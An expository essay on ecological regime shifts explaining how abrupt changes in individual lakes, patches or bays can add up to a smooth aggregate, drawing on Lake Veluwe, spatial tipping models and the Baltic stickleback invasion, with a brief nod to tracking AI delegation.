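# How sudden local shifts add up to gradual change, and how finely AI delegation would have to be tracked

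## How averaging turns sudden local shifts into a smooth total

A regime shift is a large, lasting change in how a system behaves, and it usually happens faster than the change that causes it. Ecologists use the term for lakes that turn from clear to murky, coral reefs that become overgrown with algae, and the ancient Sahara, which abruptly lost its vegetation between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago after millennia of slow decline. Markets and public opinion can change in a similar way.

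Most of these systems have many parts, and the available figures often combine them. Such a total can change smoothly even if every part changes abruptly, because the parts change at different times. This matters to anyone who has only the total, whether for forests, lakes or the decisions that organisations have handed to AI systems. The smallest part that shifts as a whole is a *unit*, and the sum or average over all units is the *aggregate*.

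### One lake, two thresholds

Land reclamation created Lake Veluwe, in the central Netherlands, in 1957. The lake is 1.5 metres deep on average, and at first its water was so clear that the bottom was visible even in summer. Meadows of stoneworts (plant-like algae of the genus *Chara*) covered much of the bottom. Then waste-water plants and streams from farmland loaded the lake with phosphorus. By the early 1970s the stoneworts had gone, a cyanobacterium, *Planktothrix*, bloomed all year round, and visibility was less than 20 centimetres. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) reconstructed this sequence from more than 30 years of monitoring in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*.

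Phosphorus is the *driver* here, the slowly changing outside condition that pushes the lake towards a shift. Strictly, the driver is the phosphorus load entering the lake, but the concentration in the water is a more convenient measure. The *threshold* is the value of the driver at which a unit shifts. In Lake Veluwe the stoneworts disappeared at total phosphorus concentrations above 0.20 milligrams per litre.

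Water managers cut the phosphorus load in 1979, from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Phosphorus and algae in the water soon fell to roughly a quarter of their peaks, but the lake stayed murky. The first stoneworts returned only around 1990, when phosphorus had dropped below 0.10 milligrams per litre, half the level at which they had vanished. This pattern, in which a shift is undone only at a lower value of the driver than the one that caused it, is called *hysteresis*.

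This happens because feedbacks hold each state in place. Plants keep sediment on the bottom, compete with algae for nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. Once the plants are gone, wind and bottom-feeding fish stir up the mud, and too little light gets through for plants to grow back. Clear water spread across all of Lake Veluwe from 1996, after fishermen had reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

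Not every sudden change has this structure. Scheffer and Carpenter, in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (2003), distinguish three ways a system can respond to a driver. It may follow the driver smoothly, change steeply around a critical value but return by the same path, or have two stable states over a range of driver values, with different thresholds for leaving a state and returning to it. A jump in a time series could come from either of the last two, or from a system that follows its driver smoothly if the driver itself jumped. Field data can therefore suggest alternative stable states but not prove them, as Ibelings and colleagues acknowledge for the lake they studied.

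Researchers dispute how common such shifts are, even in shallow lakes. Capon (2015) and a working group reviewed 135 freshwater papers with terms for sudden change in their titles and keywords, a sample that ought to favour the theory. They found little empirical evidence for regime shifts, except for some clear-to-turbid shifts in shallow temperate lakes. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer, Jeppesen and others used simulations and data from 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They argue that, over several years, chlorophyll (a measure of algae) follows nutrients closely enough to make the idea of two states unnecessary.

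That result weakens the Veluwe story less than it seems to, because chlorophyll in Lake Veluwe also fell promptly with phosphorus, while the plants and the transparency lagged. The sediment records that Davidson and Sayer present from three shallow lakes are stronger evidence against it, since they do concern plants. They show decades of progressive biological change before the plants disappeared, with no clear sign of a jump. Lake Veluwe's stoneworts also declined over several years. Their cover, estimated from counts of the birds that ate them, shrank from about 60% of the lake in the early 1960s to about 10% in 1967. Any claim that a given unit shifts abruptly therefore needs evidence.

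### Slower recovery as a warning

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a threshold. This is *critical slowing down*. The feedbacks that pull the system back to its usual state weaken, so that the effect of a storm or a cold summer lingers. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), show with a simple model why two statistics should then rise. Let y(n) be the system's distance from its usual state at time n, and let a random shock arrive at every step:

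y(n+1) = a · y(n) + σ · ε(n)

Here ε(n) is a random number with standard deviation 1, σ sets the size of the shocks, and *a* is the fraction of a deviation that survives to the next step. The same *a* is the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, the correlation of the series with its own previous value. Near a threshold the recovery rate approaches zero and *a* approaches 1. The variance of y is

σ² / (1 − a²)

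and it grows without limit as *a* approaches 1. Suppose *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the shocks stay the same size. After five steps 59% of a disturbance is still present, where before only 3% was, and the variance is about four times as large.

An *early-warning signal* is a rise in a statistic, such as variance or autocorrelation, that is meant to reveal critical slowing down before a shift. Scheffer and colleagues compared a low harvest rate with one close to collapse in a model of a harvested population. At the higher rate, the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90 and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091.

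Tests on whole ecosystems are rarer. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which ecologists added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web completed its transition. The researchers manipulated only one lake, but they caused the change themselves and had a second lake for comparison, which most work in this field lacks.

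Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, found 229 papers that applied such signals to real data. Of these, 67.8% reported success and 3.4% reported failure. The reviewers distrust this tally because most of the studies looked back at shifts the researchers already knew about, and because negative results are less likely to be published. The same signals also come before smooth, reversible changes, a problem that more honest reporting would not remove. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, add that variance and autocorrelation can both rise in a linear system with no threshold if the character of the outside noise changes. Rising autocorrelation is therefore a reason to look more closely at a unit, but it does not show that a jump is coming.

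### From one unit to many

From 1986 to 1995, Lake Veluwe had both clear water above the stoneworts and turbid water in its deeper parts, with sharp boundaries between them. Monitoring staff measured transparency in the shipping channel, the deepest part of the lake, and pooled water from five or six places into one sample to measure phosphorus and algae. They estimated plant cover in squares of 100 by 100 metres. Only the plant cover estimates could show one patch of the lake changing while another did not.

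Separate sites differ too. In *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, Mooij and co-authors used a computer model of lake ecosystems to calculate the phosphorus load at which different kinds of lake would switch. Scheffer and Carpenter point out that on land, a drying climate kills forest on dry sites first, while moist and fertile sites keep their trees much longer. Such differences between units, above all in their thresholds, are called *heterogeneity*.

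Their effect on the aggregate follows in a few lines. Take N units, each with its own threshold θᵢ, and suppose that no unit's state has any influence on another's. The driver F rises slowly. Unit i stays in its old state, which counts as 0, until F reaches θᵢ, and then jumps to the new state, which counts as 1. At any moment the units that have shifted are exactly those with thresholds at or below F. The share that has shifted is therefore

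A(F) = (number of units with θᵢ ≤ F) / N

The right-hand side is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds, so the aggregate curve depends only on that distribution, not on how sharply each unit jumps or by what mechanism. The slope of the curve at F is the density of thresholds there, so the curve is steep where thresholds are close together and shallow where they are sparse. Michard and Bouchaud (2005), in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, derive the same result for people who face a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to buy a product. As long as people don't imitate each other, average opinion follows the distribution of their existing inclinations.

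Suppose there are 100 units whose thresholds follow a normal distribution around 50. A normal distribution with standard deviation s has a peak density of about 0.4/s. With s = 10, at most about 4 units shift for each unit by which F rises. With s = 1, about 40 do. (That is the slope at the very peak; over the whole step from 49.5 to 50.5 the count is 38, since the density falls away on either side.)

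| Driver value F | Units shifted, s = 10 | Units shifted, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 0 |
| 45 | 31 | 0 |
| 49 | 46 | 16 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 51 | 54 | 84 |
| 55 | 69 | 100 |
| 60 | 84 | 100 |

Every unit in both columns makes the same complete jump, but the total in the first column rises gradually over about 40 units of F, while the second column's total looks like a collapse.

The total changes smoothly only if the units are numerous and none of them is too large. Each shift here moves the total by 1 percentage point, but a unit that accounted for 30% of the total would move it by 30 points at once, however widely the thresholds were spread. The curve shows the response to the driver, F, not to time, so the total changes gradually over time only if F does. If F rose from 40 to 60 within a year, 68 of the 100 units in the wide distribution would shift in that year.

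Units can be independent in this sense and still resemble their neighbours. Sites along a gradient of temperature or rainfall may have thresholds in geographical order, so a rising driver tips them one after another. On a map this looks like a chain reaction, although no site causes the next to tip. Hastings and colleagues call this quasi-cascading.

### What a smooth total leaves open

In a second population of 100 units, each unit moves gradually from 0 to 1 as F rises, following the same curve as the first population's average when s = 10. The two populations therefore have the same average at every value of F. When F is 50, both totals are 50, but in the first population 50 units have changed completely and 50 have not changed at all, while in the second every unit has changed halfway.

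A longer or more precise record of the total will not distinguish the two populations. Any curve that rises from 0 to 1 without falling back is the cumulative distribution of some set of thresholds, so an account based on sudden shifts will always fit it. An account in which each unit moves with the total fits equally well. Data on single units would distinguish them. At F = 50 the standard deviation across units is 0.5 in the first population and zero in the second, and the record of any one unit would show either a step or a slope. Observing the total as the driver falls might also help, because hysteresis can persist in an average of many patches.

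The difference matters in practice. In the first population, a unit with a threshold of 50 shows no change when F is 49, even though it is about to change completely. Someone responsible for that unit couldn't tell this from the total, which has been rising by 4 points at a time.

A steep total is ambiguous as well, since closely spaced thresholds, a jump in the driver or influence between the units could each produce it. Interpreting a total therefore requires knowing three things about the units. The first is whether each unit shifts abruptly, which can be determined only from records of single units, taken often enough to catch a shift in progress. The second is how widely the thresholds are spread. If the units jump independently, the slope of the total against the driver shows this directly; otherwise someone has to find out when each unit shifted. The third is how strongly the units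 are *coupled*, or how much the state of one affects the others. The derivation above set this influence to zero, but with enough of it, as when people imitate one another, the total can jump even if the thresholds are far apart.

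## Model ecosystems whose patches tip at different levels of stress

Real patches of landscape are rarely as isolated as the units in the derivation above, because seeds, fish and water move between them. In *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems*, Van Nes and Scheffer (2005) examined how much of the smoothing remains when neighbouring patches exchange organisms. They ran three ecosystem models with alternative stable states, each on a row of patches (a one-dimensional lattice). A local factor, such as soil fertility or water level, differed from patch to patch, while an overall driver, such as nutrient load or rainfall, changed slowly for the whole row. The local factor either varied at random along the row or changed smoothly from one end to the other.

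With negligible dispersal, the average across patches changed gradually, as the derivation predicts. But when van Nes and Scheffer reversed the driver, the average always showed hysteresis, because each patch did.

### A smooth total that does not retrace its path

A standard equation for a patch with two stable states shows why:

dx/dt = s + h + x − x³

Here x is the state of the patch, s is the stress on the whole landscape (the driver), and h is the local environment, which adds to the stress or offsets it. When s + h = 0, the patch can rest at x = −1, the low state, or at x = 1, the high state. If the stress rises, a patch in the low state stays there until s + h reaches 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385, the largest value of x³ − x for negative x. The low state then disappears, and the patch tips, or jumps, to the high state. By symmetry, it jumps back only when s + h falls to −0.385.

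In a model with many patches that exchange nothing, the values of h are spaced evenly from −0.3 to 0.3. The patch with h = 0.3 tips at s = 0.085 and the patch with h = −0.3 tips at s = 0.685. The total rises steadily between those values. When s is lowered again, the first patch does not return until s = −0.085, and the last returns at s = −0.685.

| Stress s | Share tipped as s rises | Share tipped as s falls |
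|---|---|---|
| −0.685 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 31% |
| −0.385 | 0% | 50% |
| −0.085 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.085 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.385 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 100% |
| 0.685 | 100% | 100% |

The rising and falling curves lie 0.77 apart at every share, exactly the width of the hysteresis in one patch. Averaging has turned the two vertical jumps into slopes without bringing them closer together. A manager who has seen the total climb by a few points with each small increase in stress therefore can't count on each small decrease to lower it by a similar amount.

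Reversing the stress early also helps less than the total suggests. Suppose the stress rises to 0.2 and then starts to fall. Only 19% of the patches have tipped, but they are the ones with the highest h, which keeps pushing them towards the high state as the stress falls. None of them returns until s falls to −0.57. The first patches to tip are the last to return because h moves both thresholds of a patch by the same amount. A local factor that changed only one threshold would give a different order.

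### Fronts between the two states

Dispersal lets a patch in one state push its neighbours towards that state. Bastiaansen, Dijkstra and von der Heydt (2021), in *Partial tipping in a spatially heterogeneous world*, analyse this by adding diffusion to the same local equation. With z for position along the row and D for the strength of the exchange, it becomes

∂x/∂t = D ∂²x/∂z² + s + h(z) + x − x³

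The new term pulls each patch towards the level of its surroundings. Suppose first that h is zero everywhere, with the left half of the row in the high state and the right half in the low state. A narrow transition zone, or *front*, separates them. Near the front, high patches pull their low neighbours up and low patches pull their high neighbours down, so the front moves unless the two effects balance.

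The direction in which the front moves depends on the *potential* of each state, which one can picture as the depth of a valley. The state with the deeper valley expands into the other, at a speed proportional to the difference in depth. At one value of the driver, the *Maxwell point*, the valleys are equally deep and the front stands still. For this equation, the Maxwell point is s = 0, halfway between the thresholds of −0.385 and 0.385.

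In a uniform landscape, the two states can therefore coexist permanently only at exactly the Maxwell point. At any other value of s, one of them eventually occupies everything. In *Resilience of Alternative States in Spatially Extended Ecosystems*, van de Leemput, van Nes and Scheffer (2015) modelled this for a harvested population, with the maximal mortality from harvesting as the driver. With their parameter values, an isolated patch has two stable states for any mortality between about 1.79 and 2.60. The Maxwell point lies at 2.35, below which a large landscape full of the species recovers from local disturbances of any size. Above it, the landscape still looks healthy, but losing one sufficiently large area sets off a front that empties the rest.

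Restoration then has to be nearly complete. In one simulation of a landscape 50 metres long, more than 90% of the length had to return to the high-biomass state, or the remaining degraded strip would slowly spread again.

A moving front makes the total change smoothly over time even though every patch has the same thresholds and the driver may hardly have changed, because the front takes time to cross the landscape. Close to the Maxwell point, it moves very slowly. Van de Leemput and colleagues offer Lake Veluwe as an example. In 1993 ecologists took its mixture of clear and turbid patches for stable coexistence, but by 1999 the clear patches had merged across almost the entire lake. The removal of bream had also changed conditions across the lake, so the example isn't a clean one. Ecologists have also proposed that a moving front explains the shift from predatory fish to stickleback in Baltic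 coastal bays.

### When only part of a landscape tips

If h varies along the row, so does the Maxwell point. A front advancing into less favourable ground slows down and stops where s + h(z) = 0. If a disturbance pushes it further, it retreats, because the other state has the deeper valley there. The front is therefore pinned at the stopping point, provided that each state lies on the side that favours it. Bastiaansen and colleagues derive this condition by approximating fronts as narrow compared with the distances over which h changes, and they note that a rigorous proof would need more work.

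A system can then cross a tipping point and reorganise only in part. Bastiaansen and colleagues called this partial tipping in their preprint and *fragmented tipping* in the version published in 2022. They illustrate it with five simple models, the most familiar of which describes the planet's ice cover. Because ice reflects sunlight, a model that treats the Earth as uniform has only two stable states, ice-free and completely frozen. A model that includes latitude, with less sunlight at the poles and heat flowing towards them, also has stable states with ice only at the poles.

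The worked example changes considerably if the patches are arranged in a row with a little exchange between them, and h falls smoothly from 0.3 at one end to −0.3 at the other. Starting from the low state everywhere, the first patch still tips at about s = 0.085, but it now creates a front that tips every patch where s + h is positive. This tips 64% of the row without any further increase in s. The front is then pinned where s + h = 0, so it advances gradually as s increases and reaches the far end at s = 0.3. Without exchange, the last patch doesn't tip until s = 0.685. When s is lowered again, no patch returns to the low state until s = −0.085, when 64% of the row returns at once. The rest follows by s = −0.3. On a graph of the share tipped against s, the loop encloses about a third of the area it did without exchange.

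Van Nes and Scheffer found the same sequence in their three models. The overall response along a smooth gradient was gradual, and the hysteresis was much smaller. Most of the remaining hysteresis occurred in the initial phase, before any patch had shifted. As soon as the first patch shifted, it caused its neighbours to shift in a domino effect.

How much of the row tips in that first run depends on how steep and how long the gradient is. If h ranged from −1 to 1 instead, the first run would cover only 19% of the row. With a range that wide, the two ends of the row can also allow only one state each, so a front is always present and nothing has to start it. In that situation, van de Leemput and colleagues found no hysteresis, and the boundary moved back and forth with the driver.

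By contrast, when van Nes and Scheffer let patches exchange organisms and varied local conditions at random along the row, the response "tends to remain surprisingly catastrophic", with hardly less hysteresis than in a row of identical patches. This is probably because good and bad sites are within dispersal range of each other, so there is no stretch of consistently worse ground to stop a front, and dispersal evens out the differences that would otherwise make the patches tip separately.

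The extreme case can be worked out exactly. Bastiaansen and colleagues rescale the equation by the length L of the row and find that only the ratio D/L² matters, which means that a short row and a strong exchange are mathematically the same thing. When the ratio is large, a front doesn't fit into the available space. All patches then share one state, X, which follows the average of the local equations:

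dX/dt = s + (average of h) + X − X³

In the example, the average of h is zero, so the whole row tips at s = 0.385 and returns at s = −0.385. The patches now shift together, whereas in isolation their shifts were spread over 0.6 units of stress. Predicting which of these outcomes will occur requires knowing where the patches lie and roughly how far organisms travel between them, in addition to the threshold of each patch in isolation.

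When patches are partly connected, the layout of the connections also matters. Saade, Fronhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Landscape structure and dispersal rate drive large scale catastrophic shifts*, simulated networks of 100 identical patches. Some were regular grids or random networks, while others imitated clustered land habitats or branching rivers. The networks usually shifted as a whole and showed hysteresis. On a regular grid with dispersal rates above about 0.15, the landscape always ended up entirely full or entirely empty. It could remain partly occupied only when dispersal was weaker. Intermediate dispersal and river-like branching reduced the hysteresis most. Because the patches were identical, these results isolate the effect of coupling, but they don't show how much the patches would have to differ to stop shifting together.

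### Chance births and deaths

So far the equations have contained no randomness, but real populations consist of individuals, and which of them die or reproduce is partly luck. Ecologists call this demographic noise. Villa Martín, Bonachela and colleagues (2015), in *Eluding catastrophic shifts*, studied its effect on a population whose members help one another to grow, such as dryland plants that keep moisture in the soil. Without space or chance, its density ρ follows

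dρ/dt = aρ − bρ² − cρ³

where a is the growth rate, b is negative because of the mutual help, and c limits the density. With their values of b = −2 and c = 1, an empty and a populated landscape are both stable for any a between −1 and 0.

They then placed the population on a square lattice of up to 1,024 by 1,024 sites, with dispersal between neighbouring sites and moderate noise. As in the model of van de Leemput and colleagues, the shift in a large landscape remained abrupt, but most of the hysteresis disappeared. The range of a in which both states were stable shrank to roughly −0.98 to −0.95, about 3% of its former width.

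From this starting point, Villa Martín and colleagues separately quadrupled the noise, cut dispersal to a tenth, and let b vary from site to site. Each change alone removed the jump. The density fell continuously to zero as conditions worsened, no range of conditions had two stable states, and the population could recover along the same path. The average of isolated patches also changes smoothly, but it keeps its full hysteresis.

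The simulations were unusually large because, as Villa Martín and colleagues point out, researchers have repeatedly reported abrupt transitions in models of this type that turned out to be continuous when someone ran bigger systems for longer. The simulations don't show how many real ecosystems are noisy or immobile enough to avoid a jump, because nobody has matched the model's abstract noise and dispersal rate to a particular place.

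In *Demographic noise can promote abrupt transitions in ecological systems*, Majumder, Das and colleagues (2021) model an ecosystem in which each site is either empty or holds one plant. Plants reproduce with probability p and die with probability d, and a further probability, q, describes how much neighbouring plants help each other. In an infinitely large, well-mixed population, plant cover declines smoothly as p falls if q is less than d/(1 + d), which is about 0.23 for d = 0.3, and abruptly if q is greater. A finite population of N sites also fluctuates at random, with a strength proportional to 1/√N. They show that these fluctuations can produce two alternative states even when the mutual help is too weak to do so in a large population. A small ecosystem could therefore collapse abruptly where a large one, with the same rules for every plant, would decline smoothly.

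System size explains much of the disagreement. In a small, well-mixed population, chance deaths can wipe out every plant, and none can then grow back. On a large lattice, they clear only one area, which surviving plants nearby can recolonise. Villa Martín and colleagues note that small systems in their model can also die out by chance, although the average time to extinction grows exponentially with system size.

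If a landscape consists of many small, isolated populations, chance alone will make them collapse at different times, even if they are identical. Their total can therefore decline smoothly over the years even when the populations' thresholds don't differ.

### Vegetation that rearranges itself

In dry regions, plants often grow in regular stripes or spots separated by bare ground. Soil under plants absorbs rain better than bare soil, so a clump draws in water from its surroundings, which helps the plants within it and deprives those further away. *Evasion of tipping in complex systems through spatial pattern formation* (Rietkerk et al., 2021) argues that these patterns can be a sign of resilience, although ecologists had read them as a warning that desert was near. According to the paper, a system that can rearrange itself in space may avoid the tipping point that a model without space predicts,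 and this could apply to many ecosystems and to parts of the climate system.

Many different vegetation patterns can be stable under the same rainfall. As conditions become drier, the patches shrink, and then some die and leave more water for the rest. According to *The effect of climate change on the resilience of ecosystems*, each change from one pattern to another has only a limited effect on the ecosystem's productivity. The vegetation would then decline in many small steps rather than collapse all at once, as a uniform cover would.

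Patterns of this kind don't form everywhere. *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems* (Banerjee, Baudena and colleagues, 2023) compared a dryland model with a model of the border between humid savanna and tropical forest, where grass fuels the fires that kill trees and trees shade out the grass. Self-organised patterns helped the drylands avoid tipping. At the forest border, tipping was avoided mainly because of differences between sites, much as when a gradient pins a front. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that an ecosystem's main interaction (competition for water in the drylands, fire and shade at the forest border) determines which of these ways of avoiding tipping is available to it.

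Pinto-Ramos and Martinez-Garcia (2025), in *How spatial patterns can lead to less resilient ecosystems*, object that the favourable predictions come from models of flat, endless landscapes, and that no field evidence directly links patterns to greater resilience. They model a limited area of vegetation with desert on both sides, and their plants affect each other unequally. On a slope, for instance, water runs downhill, so a plant affects those below it differently from those above.

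With equal influence in both directions, the model reproduced the usual result: patterned vegetation survived stress that killed a uniform cover. Unequal influence destabilised the edge between vegetation and desert, and a front of bare soil advanced inwards at stress levels that had been safe under equal influence. As the inequality grew, patterned vegetation lost its resistance faster than uniform vegetation, and beyond a certain point it collapsed first. Growing conditions were the same throughout the vegetated area, so the front met no better or worse ground that might have stopped it. A landscape with both a slope and strong differences between sites might behave less dramatically, but the model doesn't cover that case.

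In *Evolution shapes ecosystem resilience through spatial self-organization*, Dong, Richardson and Muneepeerakul (2026) accept that patterns let vegetation persist in drier conditions, but dispute that it declines gradually. They simulated a row with room for about 12 patches of plants, with 100 runs at each of 25 initial rainfall levels from 15 to 135 millimetres a year. Rainfall then declined slowly, in some scenarios with large swings from year to year. The plants could evolve, trading growth for drought tolerance.

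The spacing of the patches determined the size of each loss. In an irregular row, some patches have less access to water than others, so they disappear one at a time. Equal spacing gives every patch about the same supply, so they all reach their limit together, and half of them can vanish at once. In the terms used for independent units, regular spacing narrows the distribution of thresholds.

Evolution could shift this balance either way. When it ran at about 1% of the speed of ecological change, it kept patches different from one another and their spacing irregular. At about 10%, the patches became more alike, their spacing evened out, and losses became rarer but larger. Unsteady rainfall made large losses even more common. Across their scenarios with plausible rainfall and rates of evolution, Dong and colleagues estimated that about 54% of transitions abruptly removed at least half of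 the biomass. About 17% of the final collapses went directly from six or more patches to bare soil.

They compare the first of these figures with observations that about half of the world's drylands show abrupt shifts, and regard the model as a way to reconcile theory with that evidence. The match is weaker than it looks, because the first percentage is a share of simulated events and the second is a share of drylands. The model is also small. Half of its 12-patch row is only six patches, and a region contains many such rows. If the rows lost their patches in different years, the region's vegetation could still thin out smoothly, but a drought that struck them all in the same year could make the losses happen at once.

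## Baltic coastal bays that went from predatory fish to stickleback

Ecologists can check the models above against records from the Swedish coast of the Baltic Sea, which cover many separate places over several decades. Such records are rare. The coast has an archipelago up to 70 kilometres wide, and its large predatory fish, perch and pike, spawn in the shallow bays. The three-spined stickleback, a small fish that perch and pike eat, spends most of its life in the open sea and migrates to the same bays each spring to breed. From the early 1990s, stickleback numbers offshore rose nearly 50-fold. Stickleback then replaced young perch and pike in one bay after another, starting near the open sea.

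Eklöf, Sundblad and colleagues (2020), in *A spatial regime shift from predator to prey dominance*, reconstructed this change from surveys of juvenile fish in 486 bays along 1,200 kilometres of coast between 1979 and 2017. In these surveys, staff set off a small explosive charge under water, which stuns or kills small fish within about 5 metres, and then collect and count the fish. They repeated this about 16 times per bay and year on average. From the average counts, Eklöf and colleagues calculated an index of predator dominance:

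(perch + pike) / (perch + pike + stickleback)

The index is 1 if all the young fish are perch or pike and 0 if all are stickleback. Perch made up 96% of the predators. The team excluded nine bays much further inland than the rest, all of them full of predators, because nobody had sampled them before 2012. That left 477 bays and 833 bay-years (combinations of bay and year).

They then estimated how the chance that predators dominated a bay varied with the year and the bay's distance from the open sea, allowing for latitude and exposure to waves. In 1996, predators and stickleback were equally likely to dominate a bay about 8 kilometres from the open sea. By 2014, this point had moved to about 21 kilometres, or roughly 700 metres farther inland each year. The outer archipelago had bays of both kinds at first, but stickleback took over almost all of them in the 1990s. Most bays in the middle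 archipelago changed to stickleback after the early 2000s, when the first inner bays also began to change.

This type of statistical model always produces a smooth curve, so the smoothness of the fitted curve is not evidence that the regional change was gradual. The order in which the zones changed is better evidence, and so is a failed first attempt that the researchers describe in *The Stickleback Wave*, their account of the project. They looked for a single breakpoint in time between two regimes and found no clear one. The pattern became clear only when they added each bay's distance from the open sea.

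### How abrupt the local shifts were

Two tests help show whether individual bays changed abruptly. One uses the distribution of the index over all bay-years. Predators made up at least 90% of the fish in 48% of bay-years, and stickleback made up at least 90% in 42%, leaving only 10% in between. This distribution is *bimodal*, meaning that it has two peaks, as it would be if each bay changed either completely or not at all. If each bay had declined slowly along with the regional average, the surveys would have found many bays at intermediate values.

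The index exaggerates the contrast somewhat. It falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as the fish go from nine predators per stickleback to nine stickleback per predator, an 81-fold change in the ratio. But this exaggeration can't explain the two peaks. If the ratio followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, having only 10% of bay-years in the middle would require a standard deviation of more than seven powers of ten, far more than counts of fish can span. Missed fish are a more serious concern. A bay scores exactly 1 if the survey finds no stickleback, however few perch it finds, and Eklöf and colleagues acknowledge that the method often misses fish that are present. Averaging over several charges reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

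Two peaks could also arise if the bays had two kinds of habitat, so Eklöf and colleagues checked water depth, temperature, salinity and turbidity. Salinity and turbidity explained about 11% of the variation their model had left unexplained, and the two peaks remained.

Bimodality is also consistent with shifts that take several years. As a rough guide, a bay that was between the two extremes for 10% of the 39 years would have taken about four years to change.

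The other test needs a long series from one place, and the longest comes from Forsmark, north of Stockholm. Researchers sampled fish there in 34 years between 1981 and 2017 because the area served as a comparison for studying the effects of warm cooling water from a nuclear power plant. A *change-point* analysis estimates how many breaks there are in such a series and when they occurred. It found one break at Forsmark, in 2004. Perch were dominant before it and stickleback after it. Eklöf and colleagues ran the analysis on a transformed index, equivalent to the logarithm of the ratio of perch to stickleback, so the compression at the ends of the original scale didn't create the break.

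The change in the Forsmark series is less sharp than a single date suggests. Perch had already declined rapidly in the early 1990s, about ten years before stickleback began to increase exponentially, and nobody sampled in 2003, the year before the break. The number of incoming stickleback may also have risen steeply at about the same time. *The effect of shifts in fish community structure on PCDD/F temporal variability*, a study of pollutants in seabirds, dates the start of a new phase in the offshore fish community of the central Baltic, with a sharp increase in stickleback, to 2002. A bay that simply followed the number of incoming stickleback could therefore have changed quickly without having two stable states.

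Surveyors visited 75% of the other bays in only one year, so those bays can't settle the question. To check whether the bays with many visits had distorted the regional result, Eklöf and colleagues picked one year at random for each bay, refitted the model and repeated this 500 times. The effects of time and distance remained, and these two alone are enough to make the boundary move inland, so the advance of stickleback is fairly secure. The interaction between time and distance, which makes the transition from stickleback to predators less steep over time, was significant in only 29% of the runs. The smaller sample may explain this, but the change in the boundary's shape is less certain than its movement.

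The main follow-up study, *Predation and spatial connectivity interact to shape ecosystem resilience* (Olin, Bergström and colleagues, 2024), analysed more than 7,000 samplings from 2001 to 2020 along about 680 kilometres of the same coast. In the few places sampled repeatedly, the change to stickleback appeared to be drawn out. Some bays alternated between the two states for a time, which ecologists call *flickering*, and some had years when neither predatory fish nor stickleback clearly dominated. The local shifts were therefore abrupt compared with four decades of regional change, but they probably took more than a year.

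### Stickleback that eat young perch and pike

Adult perch and pike eat stickleback, while stickleback eat the eggs and larvae of perch and pike. Adult predators can therefore protect their young if there are many of them in a bay, but a large stickleback population can prevent the predators from replacing themselves. Ecologists call this *predator–prey reversal*. People on the coast have long known that stickleback eat fish eggs and larvae, and *The Stickleback Wave* quotes a Swedish newspaper that described it in 1898.

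In 2014, Eklöf and colleagues tested whether this feedback was strong enough to matter outside the laboratory. They chose 32 bays along 360 kilometres of coast, mostly more than 10 kilometres apart, that varied in exposure and distance from the open sea. In May they caught adult fish in nets overnight, and in August they counted the young. They also measured plant cover and plankton, since young perch need both shelter and food.

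They then used path analysis to compare 14 diagrams of possible cause and effect. In the diagram that fitted the data best, bays with more adult perch and pike in spring had fewer adult stickleback. An increase of one standard deviation in the predators went with a decrease of 0.53 standard deviations in stickleback. Bays with more adult stickleback in spring had fewer young perch and pike in late summer. Adult predators were linked to the number of their own young only through stickleback, as one would expect if the adults help their offspring mainly by eating stickleback that would otherwise prey on them.

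The evidence comes from one year, and path analysis can't rule out causes that nobody measured. The result also depended on leaving out one bay, which had no young perch or pike. The team suspected that the young had already swum away. Without that bay, the share of variation explained rose from 17% to 37%. A result this sensitive needs other support, and earlier experiments provide some. They showed that stickleback can reduce the number of young perch and pike.

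A feedback within each bay doesn't explain why the change moved inland. In the models of fronts, a patch that has tipped pushes its neighbours towards the same state, whereas a bay full of stickleback adds to a common stock that can reach any bay. According to Olin and colleagues, stickleback form a single genetic population along the whole Swedish Baltic coast, and the young leave for the open sea at the end of summer. As the common stock grows, the outer bays receive the most fish and change first, and the inner bays follow when enough stickleback reach them. This resembles a moving front, but much of it could be quasi-cascading, with the bays simply tipping in the order of their thresholds.

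Olin and colleagues' data fit this account. Distance from the open sea, wave exposure and the density of stickleback offshore together explained 34% of the variation in predator dominance. Adding temperature, fishing, nearby spawning habitat, and seals and cormorants raised this only to 38%. The comparison is confounded by habitat, since bays far from the open sea and sheltered from waves also suit perch and pike better.

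Perch and pike typically move less than 10 kilometres, which is enough to connect neighbouring bays. Olin and colleagues measured this connection as the area of suitable spawning habitat within 10 kilometres, giving more weight to closer habitat. Bays with more of this habitat were more likely to have kept their predators, presumably because fish from nearby could replace losses. The benefit disappeared where seals and cormorants, which eat adult perch and pike, were abundant, probably because too few fish were left to move. Movement between bays can therefore slow a shift as well as spread it, depending on which species moves.

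### Surveys that missed the change

Fishers in the Kalmar Strait, in south-east Sweden, noticed in the mid-1990s that young perch and pike were disappearing. According to *The Stickleback Wave*, people thought the causes were local. Authorities tightened fishing rules and restored coastal wetlands as nurseries, with some success, but the losses spread to other parts of the coast. The strait lies directly on the open sea, so it was among the first places that rising numbers of stickleback affected.

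Eklöf and colleagues suggest three reasons why such a large change went relatively unnoticed. The change was gradual across the coast as a whole. The regular fish monitoring programme excluded small fish such as stickleback, and it was concentrated in the inner archipelago, which the stickleback had not yet reached.

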